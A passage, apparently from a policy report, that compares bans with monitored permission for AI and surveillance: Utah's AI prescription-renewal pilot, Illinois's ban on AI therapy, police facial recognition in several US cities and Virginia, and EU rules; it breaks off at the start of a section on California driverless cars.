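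The law's recitals, which give its reasons, support this reading. They describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, mention the scale of abuse that AI allows, and present the ban partly as a way to clarify suppliers' duties. Lawmakers wrote exceptions and conditions where they saw legitimate uses, even though consent is difficult to verify.

There is nonetheless some evidence for a monitoring motive. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on sexualised deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise existing EU rules for acting only after the harm and for relying on victims to find and report images. Banning the tool avoids having to find every image. The team searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material, but found live manipulated images of only eight.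 Most of the others appeared on pages that advertised undressing tools beside their biographies, or in search results left over from removed content.

Shultz and colleagues also found that most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU, whose owners may ignore a fine. They want regulators to put duties on app stores, payment companies and web hosts, which are easier to find. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and that European companies can still export systems that are illegal at home.

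Regulators can reach large platforms more easily, but the Commission's first source of information about them may be poor. When an AI system is built into a very large platform, the European Union's new law makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining it. The AI Office can still investigate on its own. If it waits for the platform's report, that report may leave out the AI system, as X's did with Grok.

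## AI prescription renewals in Utah and the ban on AI therapy in Illinois

Utah, like the EU, relies on reports from the companies it supervises. But when it allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions in 2026, it also required a doctor to check every renewal at first, with lighter checks to follow if the results were good. Illinois had banned AI from giving therapy a few months earlier. Both states had to decide whether software could do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and neither could monitor every conversation between a patient and a chatbot.

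### Utah's temporary waivers

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with the power to suspend particular state rules for particular companies, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. A company submits a deployment and safety plan, and the office can grant it a temporary agreement. The office's director, Zachary Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he wanted companies to be able to proceed "without waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out".

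Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, asked Utah for permission to have its AI renew prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms and, despite its title, was signed by all the parties in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for practising medicine without a licence, or against doctors merely for letting the AI issue renewals under their names. Federal law and privacy law still applied, and patients could still sue Doctronic.

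The agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 more. The office can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which is much easier than revoking an ordinary professional licence. A regulator that can withdraw permission this easily doesn't need to be as certain before granting it.

### How the system renews a prescription

A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. The chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses, allergies or recent laboratory tests. It also checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines.

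If the case fits clinical guidelines, the system can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Each renewal in Utah cost $4 at launch, according to Medical Economics (2026).

The system must refer a case to a doctor if pharmacy records show a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is complex or raises a safety concern. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if they have doubts.

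The signed agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote that the list also excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The claim about monitoring is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The list also includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office itself describes kidney tests as relevant in the same memorandum.

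Some of these conditions are easy to verify. An inspector with pharmacy records could check that every renewed drug was on the list and that no dose had changed. To check whether the chatbot asked the right questions, the inspector would need the conversations. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review, so the evidence should exist, but Doctronic holds it.

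### The review stages

Doctors review fewer of the system's decisions as the pilot progresses, an approach similar to California's graded permits for driverless cars.

| Stage | Patients covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of referred cases |

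Other accounts describe these stages differently. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Medical Economics both describe doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a 10 percent sampling rate for the second stage. The signed agreement counts patients across the whole programme, rather than renewals in each drug class, and requires full review in the second stage.

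The agreement sorts its 192 drugs into nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews per class would mean 2,250 reviews before the system could work alone. Requiring only 250 patients in total would average little more than one patient per drug. Commonly prescribed drugs would account for most of those reviews, and the system might reach the second stage without a doctor having checked any renewals of some other drugs.

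The agreement also sets no minimum score for moving to the next stage, though it lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI. State officials have since written that the system must show "consistent safety" before it advances, a standard they can apply strictly or leniently.

### What Doctronic reports

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report on how many requests the AI approved and denied, how many a doctor reviewed and how often the doctor and the AI agreed. The report also covers complaints and includes a random selection of cases with personal details removed. Doctronic must separately report any harm to a patient from a renewal, but only if it becomes aware of the harm. It may not hear about some cases, because a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding, for example, may not think to tell the company.

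After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two reports, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's public page on the pilot. The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect safety data first and data on costs and public health later. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no more than "minor-to-moderate risk".

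An outside team had also tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that these mattered mainly when someone deliberately attacked the system, and that ordinary users were fairly well protected. The outside team's test was more independent than the monthly reports, but deliberate attacks are a different problem from a patient forgetting to mention a new medicine.

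### The first five months

The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the recommended renewals, and the first reviewer agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the first reviewer wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

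Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor approved about 66 of them and the second about four more, leaving about two that neither approved. The doctors thought about 19 of the 28 referrals were justified and nine were overly cautious.

The published accounts do not give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, which covers 250 patients, so the five-month figures probably come from no more than 250 people. The number of cases could be higher, because the state could have extended the stage and some patients renewed several drugs.

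The 91 percent figure is a better guide than the 97 percent figure. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also rechecked the renewals that the first had approved, they would probably have questioned some of them. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its Medical Licensing Board, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which is mildly reassuring.

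### Agreement rates and rare harms

These figures can show that the AI is not making frequent, obvious mistakes. If it had often renewed drugs for patients who reported dangerous side effects, the doctors would presumably have noticed, even though they worked for the company.

The doctors' reviews are much weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous. A review of 250 renewals would have about a 78 percent chance of including no dangerous ones. Even with 1,250 reviews, one for each patient in the first two stages, that chance would be about 29 percent. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent.

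The third stage would produce more data, but reviewers would check a smaller share of it. If the system made 10,000 renewals and ten were dangerous, a random 5 percent sample would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent sample about 35 percent of the time. The sampling is meant to reveal whether the system has become unreliable, and it would stop very few individual errors because the patient would usually have the drug before anyone reviewed the renewal.

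These calculations optimistically assume that a doctor recognises every dangerous renewal. The doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the chatbot didn't ask about black stools (a sign of internal bleeding), or the patient didn't mention them, the doctor might approve the same dangerous renewal as the AI. People in the experiment that Mukundan and colleagues described similarly left out details.

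A better test would be to follow patients after their renewals and compare their hospital visits with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. The state could also send in trained test patients for whom it already knew the correct answers. Both methods would cost more than counting agreements, but their evidence would not depend on the chatbot's own records.

Utah had little evidence at the start. Doctronic's application cited its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's 81 percent of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on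 refills before the launch.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarised an article by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, reported no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. The state's slides also list outside validation of the data that Doctronic reports, which addresses the main weakness of the monthly reports. The evaluation's findings do not seem to be public yet.

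The pilot was still in its first stage in about August 2026, with doctors approving every renewal. The agreement's original term ended in late October, and neither side appears to have announced whether they extended it. There is therefore still no evidence from Utah on how well the system works without a doctor's approval.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this check could stay on outdated treatment for years.

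The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

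This was a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, since doctors were still approving each renewal. It did not answer the board's broader objection, because the pilot is meant to eventually stop requiring their approval. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar point when it wrote to the office that renewal is not an administrative task that the state can safely treat as low risk.

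The state responded to some of the medical concerns. Its May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the slides list one drug as removed. The memorandum also proposed that the system ask anyone renewing certain blood thinners about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer them to a doctor if they answered yes to any question. These patients would also need current laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised these risks in public, giving the regulator expertise it had apparently not fully used before the launch.

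Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but usually not their kidney function, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. According to the same memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical records or arrange a free video visit with a doctor. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage these steps and record why patients declined, because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement might exclude the people the service could help most.

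A regulator that permitted only what it could verify would have chosen the strict rule. The office replied that ordinary medicine doesn't meet that standard either. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. The comparison is fair, but the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient and that missing information matters most for chronic diseases, the pilot's main target. Mello also worries about losing the check-ups that doctors schedule when prescriptions expire.

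Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license medical AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors and Doctronic both have an economic interest in handling renewals, but the board's concern about blood thinners is reasonable regardless of who raises it.

The case gives the monitoring explanation some support. Utah granted permission partly because it could require a doctor to approve each renewal, which is a strong check, and could end the pilot quickly. But Boyd said the waivers were meant to keep regulation from delaying new technology, and the office's purpose was to find ways to permit it.

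### What Illinois banned

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to people in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.

Licensed therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own. It may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. This rule resembles the first stage of Utah's pilot, in which a professional approves the software's recommendations. But Utah's system also questions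 patients directly, which an Illinois therapist could not delegate to AI.

The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. General chatbots such as ChatGPT can therefore probably keep discussing a user's sadness or anxiety as long as nobody offers them as therapy. The boundary is uncertain because a long conversation about depression may resemble treatment, whatever the company calls it.

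The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the law and can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. It can investigate suspected violations, but companies don't have to report conversations or test results to it. An official can check an app's advertising in a few minutes, but it would be much harder to find out whether a chatbot marketed for "wellness" is treating someone's depression.

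Companies responded quickly to the ban. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app designed for AI therapy, had stopped serving users in Illinois. Another company, Earkick, had stopped describing its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care", although the change may not have been a response to the Illinois ban alone. No fine against an AI company appears to have become public.

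Ash complained that the law left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The argument has some merit, although the company had an obvious interest in making it. A person in Illinois who can no longer use a therapy app can easily open a general chatbot, which the department has even less reason to examine. Becker, Murphy and Grossman's worry about pushing buyers into an illegal market applies only loosely here, because the substitute is legal and usually free.

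### Why Illinois chose a ban

Patient safety was the main public argument for the law. Its stated purpose is to protect people from unlicensed or unqualified providers, including "unregulated" AI systems. When the state announced the law, officials stressed the risk of dangerous advice, citing the same methamphetamine experiment as the California committee. Representative Bob Morgan, a sponsor, said chatbots had pushed people in crisis towards dangerous behaviour.

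The state's announcement also openly promised to protect the jobs of Illinois's "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill. The law passed unanimously, so it is impossible to tell from the vote which argument persuaded legislators. Therapists tend to know the risks of AI therapy and also to benefit from the ban, so their support is weak evidence about either motive.

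Illinois officials did not argue that AI therapy had to be banned because they could not monitor it. Weak monitoring capacity may have been a factor, since a department that licenses individuals has little experience inspecting software. But nothing in the law suggests that legislators considered testing, incident reports or a supervised trial and rejected them as unenforceable. The law has no end date, and a company cannot earn an exemption by showing good results.

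Utah is a useful comparison because it has also allowed AI in mental health. According to the National Law Review, its AI office made an earlier agreement with ElizaChat, an app that schools can offer teenagers for their mental health. A 2025 Utah law also permits mental-health chatbots under conditions that include telling users they are talking to an AI and restricting the sale of their data. Utah officials have no obvious advantage over Illinois officials in observing private conversations. The states differed more in their willingness to experiment, and Utah had an office that could grant exceptions.

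### How checkable the right answer is

Prescription renewals are easier to monitor than therapy, which is still a good argument for treating the two uses differently, even if Illinois legislators did not make it. Reviewers can check much of a renewal against records, such as whether the patient has a prescription for 10 milligrams, and guidelines specify many of the tests and interactions that matter. Therapy has fewer such reference points. Two competent therapists may answer the same client differently, and a comforting reply may do harm only after weeks of repetition.

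This difference is one of degree. A reviewer can easily recognise the worst failures in therapy, such as encouraging suicide, while the Utah doctors considered 31 percent of the AI's referrals unnecessary. Researchers can also measure whether therapy helps, even when they cannot identify the correct reply. In a Dartmouth team's trial of 210 adults, published in 2025, symptoms of depression fell considerably more among people using the team's therapy chatbot, Therabot, than among those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages and contacted participants when something went wrong.

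Illinois could have allowed therapy chatbots only in supervised trials like the Dartmouth one, which would have kept most of the market closed while producing evidence. Supervision would become harder with more users. The Dartmouth staff were following about a hundred people who had agreed to it. A company with a million users would have to rely on samples or software to find dangerous conversations, and users might reasonably object to strangers reading what they wrote.

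## Police facial recognition

Unlike Utah and Illinois, which were regulating companies and therapists, a city that restricts facial recognition is regulating its own police, who decide what goes into a case file and may be the only people who know a search took place. Since 2019, American cities and states have tried both banning police use and allowing it under conditions, and police have broken both kinds of rule.

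### Searching a photograph and scanning a crowd

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how closely the face resembles others. Police use it in two ways.

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera. The software compares it with a database of mugshots, driving-licence photographs or images copied from the web and returns the most similar faces. Someone then decides whether any of them is the suspect. Live scanning starts with a watch list of people the police want to find. The software compares every face that passes a camera with the list and alerts officers when the similarity is above a set threshold.

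| | Search of a photograph | Live scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces the software checks | One unknown person's | Everyone's who passes the camera |
| What a full record contains | Who searched, when and why, the picture, and the results | The watch list, the threshold, each alert and what officers did next |
| Who holds the record | The agency that ran the search, which may not be the one investigating | Whoever runs the cameras |
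| What outsiders can notice | Almost nothing | The cameras, but not the software behind them |

Records of facial recognition searches seldom reach a court. MacMillan (2024), reporting for the Washington Post, found that investigators rarely mention the searches in police reports. Police treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence, so prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. Defence lawyers often catch police breaking rules, but they can't challenge a search if they don't know it happened.

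### San Francisco's ban

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The policy review behind the ban began with a case in which an automatic licence-plate reader wrongly identified Denise Green's car as stolen and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits. Supporters of the ban argued that facial recognition misidentifies people of colour and threatens privacy, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco*. The ban did not apply to federal agencies, businesses or private individuals.

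Weak monitoring does not explain San Francisco's ban on facial recognition well. The same ordinance let city departments use other surveillance tools, such as plate readers, if they reported them and got approval. If supervisors had simply doubted that they could monitor the police, they would have had as much reason to ban plate readers. They seem to have thought facial recognition was more harmful.

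The reporting duty later exposed breaches of the ban. In an annual report, the police disclosed that officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches in 2020 and 2021. According to MacMillan, two officers had asked a fusion centre, an office where police agencies pool information, and one of them had also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests had violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences on the department. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted breaches.

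The true number could be higher. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, said the police commonly sent pictures of suspects to other agencies, which might search them without being asked. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the head of the regional fusion centre said his analysts always pass on a lead when they find a match. If they do this unprompted, no San Francisco officer has made a request, so the department may think it has nothing to report.

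Austin, Texas, tried to close this gap in 2020 by also banning its employees from using information obtained through facial recognition. Its officers still received the results of at least 13 searches from police in the suburb of Leander, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. The Post learned of these searches from records requests and confidential sources. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports that the police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, openly said his department could use results from outside agencies and businesses, although the city's ban contains no such exception.

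### How New Orleans police bypassed the rules

New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. In 2020 local reporters discovered that the state police and the FBI were running searches for the city's detectives, and a month later the city council banned the technology by 6 votes to 1. The police superintendent said he had not known his department had access, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

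This ban supports the monitoring explanation better than San Francisco's does. Jason Williams, the council member behind the ordinance, complained that nothing controlled how police used the technology "or how we are informed of its use". He and a colleague wanted a ban at least until the city had a comprehensive policy or the technology improved. But by then the council had removed from the draft the approval procedures, oversight and regular reports that would have covered the city's whole surveillance system. The council had failed to notice the practice it banned, and it did little to ensure that it would notice similar ones in future.

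The council replaced the ban with conditions in July 2022, after a rise in homicides. Officers could request a search only when investigating violent crimes or missing persons, and only after trying other methods and getting a supervisor's approval. A state fusion centre ran the search, and at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police had to send the council quarterly reports. Council members had wanted a judge to approve each request, but The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that they dropped this requirement when judges said they did not know enough about the technology.

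The official route was slow and produced little. It led to no arrests in its first nine months, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). A federal audit found that officers made only 19 requests in 2023, one of which produced a useful match. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because of the delays and the low chance of a match.

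Officers had a quicker alternative in Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde that collects video from about 5,000 cameras on private property. About 200 of the cameras can recognise faces, and the group uses them to search for roughly 250 people on its "hot lists", according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans* (2025). When a camera found a possible match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The 2022 ordinance prohibited using facial recognition to track people in public like this.

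The Washington Post exposed the arrangement in May 2025, and Ars Technica's *New Orleans called out for sketchiest use of facial recognition yet* (2025) summarises its findings. The cameras had contributed to dozens of arrests, none of which appeared in the department's mandatory reports to the council. At least four of the people arrested were charged with nonviolent crimes. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests since 2023, but the Post could not verify this because the city did not keep count and the nonprofit did not publish a full list.

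For about two years, the council's quarterly reports apparently revealed none of this. The council had a legal right to the reports and a schedule for receiving them, but the officers who bypassed the rules also left the alerts out of the paperwork. The Post began requesting public records in February 2025, and a police captain warned that the alerts might be a problem. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April, at first only in the district that includes the French Quarter.

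Publicity did not end the practice either. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cites emails obtained by a privacy researcher that show officers still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025. When the researcher complained, the department replied that these requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Lagarde told NPR that he still sends the police "unsolicited" tips. It is unclear whether any of this continues, because the researcher has received no records from after November.

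Two council members proposed legalising live scanning for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching, with rules for its use. One of them withdrew the proposal in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Opponents feared that immigration authorities would obtain the data. The draft prohibited sharing it with them, but a new state law made it a crime for local officials to refuse federal immigration agencies' requests for cooperation, according to French's *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (2025). Better monitoring would not have answered this objection, because the city could record every search and still have to hand over the results.

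### Virginia's ban, its replacement and the reports

In 2021, Virginia banned local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. The ban did not apply to the State Police (Insurance Journal, 2022). The legislature replaced the ban a year later. Scott Surovell, who sponsored the replacement, argued that the technology would help police solve cases faster (FFXnow, 2022). Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) also mentions lobbying by developers. Neither account suggests that Virginia had become better at monitoring its police before it lifted the ban.

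Virginia's 2022 law created a monitoring system. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* sets out the rules for campus police, and the rules for local police were similar.

| Subject | Virginia's rule from 2022 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 98 percent true positives in a federal laboratory's test, with little variation by race or sex |
| Purpose | Fourteen listed uses, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a missing person |
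| Live tracking | Prohibited |
| Arrests | A match could not help establish probable cause for a warrant |
| Records | A complete history of each user's searches |
| Reporting | An annual public report, with exceptions for sensitive investigations |
| Penalties | A misdemeanour for misuse, and dismissal after a second offence |

The accuracy rule is easy to verify because the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, publishes its results. But a true-positive rate of 98 percent means only that when the right person is in the database, the software finds them 98 times out of 100. It does not measure how often the software suggests an innocent person when the right one is missing. Software that does well on clear photographs may also do much worse on poor images. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after searching with grainy footage from a shop.

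Virginia's reports provide little information about police facial recognition because they contain no searches. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no local or campus department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The Virginia State Police reported no use from 2022 to 2024 and stopped using their software in March 2024. Their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) again reported zero searches. The legislature had asked the Department of Criminal Justice Services for recommendations on racial bias, training and accuracy, but the department had no data on which to base any.

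The department then surveyed 199 local and campus forces and received 154 usable replies. Three forces said they had used facial recognition, but none had reported it through the official system. Two had withheld their reports to protect ongoing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report.

Most of the zeros are probably genuine. The 132 forces that had never considered the technology most often cited a lack of money, and many had never thought about it. They mentioned difficulty with the policy or reporting rules only eight times, so the conditions do not seem to have deterred many forces. One force, however, said it had access "through partner agencies if the need should arise". The survey also asked about searches by other agencies, but a force that had broken the rules had little reason to admit it.

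The 2022 rules expired on 1 July 2026, and the 2021 ban on campus police using facial recognition took effect again. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council lists the whole 2022 act as expiring, so the ban on use by local police has presumably returned too. When campus police lost permission to use the technology, their duties to log searches and publish reports also ended. Virginia's monitoring had found almost nothing, but the state will have even less information under the restored ban.

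### The European Union's line

The EU AI Act treats live scanning and later searches differently. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

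A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must also approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. Police must also notify regulators of each use. The ban also covers scanning with a short delay, so police cannot avoid it by waiting a few minutes before checking faces.

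The Act permits police to search stored footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, but they must request approval within 48 hours, record the search in the case file and report their use annually. They do not need this approval to identify a suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime, which is probably the most common reason to search. These conditions are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet.

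If lawmakers had drawn the line according to what they could monitor, they would probably have been stricter about searches. Live scanning requires cameras, a watch list and staff to respond to alerts, which an inspector could ask to see, whereas an officer can arrange a search with one email. The severity of the harm explains the line better. The Act's recitals justify the ban on the grounds that live scanning affects many people at once, may make them feel constantly watched and discourage them from protesting, and leaves little time to correct mistakes.

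Monitoring had more influence on the exceptions. Court approval and notice to a regulator leave records outside the police force. New Orleans had no such records for Project NOLA's alerts. These safeguards still depend on police asking for approval, and people on the street could not tell if a force secretly switched on facial recognition in existing cameras.

The line also does not match severity perfectly. According to Stanley, Project NOLA's operators can enter a name or picture and find every appearance of that person in its recordings, which the group keeps for 30 days. Someone could use this to reconstruct a month of a person's visits to a clinic, a mosque or a lover. Such a search may reveal more than a live alert, but the Act treats it more leniently if it is linked to a crime.

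### Whether conditions can last

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued for a complete ban in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018). People can leave their phones at home, but they cannot easily hide or change their faces. Governments and companies already have the cameras and the photographs, so adding recognition costs little. Strangers in a city used to be largely anonymous because identifying them took effort, and the software removes most of that effort.

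Hartzog and Selinger objected to regulation because they expected its limits to erode. They argued that if police could use facial recognition to investigate murders, they would soon ask to use it for robberies, and each extension would look small beside what people had already accepted. By then police would have bought the equipment and come to depend on it. Hartzog and Selinger expected consent rules and warrants to make this expansion look respectable without stopping it. The EFF, a digital rights group, also holds that police should not have the technology, even if it were perfectly accurate, because they could use it to identify everyone at a protest. An accuracy requirement like Virginia's 98 percent threshold does not address this concern.

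New Orleans fits the prediction fairly well. Police moved from requesting searches for violent crimes to receiving live alerts, and council members then proposed allowing alerts for purse snatching. But the bans were also short-lived, lasting less than two years in New Orleans and about one in Virginia. A legislature willing to weaken conditions can also repeal a ban, so Hartzog and Selinger need a reason to think a ban would be politically harder to undo than conditions.

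This may be because police under a ban do not acquire equipment, contracts and trained staff, and so have less to defend. San Francisco had a handful of known requests and New Orleans had dozens of arrests, but the comparison is weak because officers in both cities had reasons to hide what they did. A ban on police equipment would not have removed Project NOLA's cameras, because the city did not own them.

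One argument for regulated use is that facial recognition might help solve crimes. An Austin officer who received Leander's results replied, "That's him!", and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault, though he was still awaiting trial in 2024. Kirkpatrick said facial recognition had helped her department identify one of ten men who escaped from the New Orleans jail in May 2025. These are anecdotes, and the official New Orleans figures are much less impressive, but a complete ban would give up whatever benefit exists.

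Regulators could also treat uses differently according to their risks. In *Face Recognition Technologies* (2020), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, recommended asking whether people have consented and whether the software is confirming one person's identity or looking for someone among many. They listed warning signs, including unexpected secondary uses, poor training data and no accessible way for people to challenge a mistake. A city could make permission conditional on avoiding some of these. An inspector could easily check that a complaints procedure exists, but would need the search logs to rule out secondary uses.

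British police have used live facial recognition openly, so there is more material for this kind of checking. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's system in 2023 and found that, at the recommended threshold and with a watch list of 10,000 people, the software would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000. At lower thresholds, it wrongly flagged Black people more often than other people. An inspector could therefore check an important safeguard by looking up the threshold in the system's records.

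*A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), by Evani Radiya-Dixit of the University of Cambridge, examined three police uses of facial recognition: live scanning by the Metropolitan Police, live scanning by South Wales Police, and a phone app that South Wales officers used to identify people. None met the audit's minimum legal and ethical standards. The forces had not published demographic data on arrests and other outcomes, so outsiders could not tell whether the technology had contributed to racial profiling. Radiya-Dixit supported banning police from using facial recognition in public spaces.

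The Cambridge audit is awkward for defenders of regulated use, who can say only that it shows outsiders can find failures when police publish documents. No comparable audit was possible in New Orleans, where the people running the system were not covered by the public-records law. Finding a failure is useful only if someone acts on it, and the Cambridge auditors had no power to stop the deployments.

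### Finding forbidden searches

A city that bans facial recognition has no search log of its own. If its police have a neighbouring force, fusion centre or private group run a search, that organisation holds the evidence and has little reason to volunteer it. The city can easily mistake an absence of reports for compliance. San Francisco partly avoided this because its police had to report on surveillance even under the ban, whereas Austin learned of its breaches from a newspaper.

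A ban could include its own monitoring. It could require officers to record every lead that came from facial recognition, including leads they had not requested, and require prosecutors to disclose those leads to the defence. A state could require fusion centres to log which force received each result and send the log to that force's city council. Auditors could then compare the two sets of records and find searches that officers had left out of case files, unless the fusion centre had left them out too.

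Federal tools would be harder for a city to monitor. A Department of Homeland Security document outlines plans to give local police the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use, and some already have access to the app, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). An officer in a city with a ban could use a phone to run a face search without emailing a neighbouring force to request one. The federal government would probably hold any log of the search, and a city council has no power to demand it.

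## Driverless cars in California

People can see a driverless car crash or block traffic on public roads, whereas police can search for a face without anyone outside the force noticing. California allows people to run cars in autonomous mode on its public roads only if they have a permit, under the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV therefore already runs something like the licensing regime that Malgieri and Pasquale proposed for other high-risk AI, in which the company has to prove its case before it starts.

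### From a safety driver to paid rides

The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies, decides whether the car may carry passengers as a service.

| Permission | Agency | What the company may do | Main requirements |
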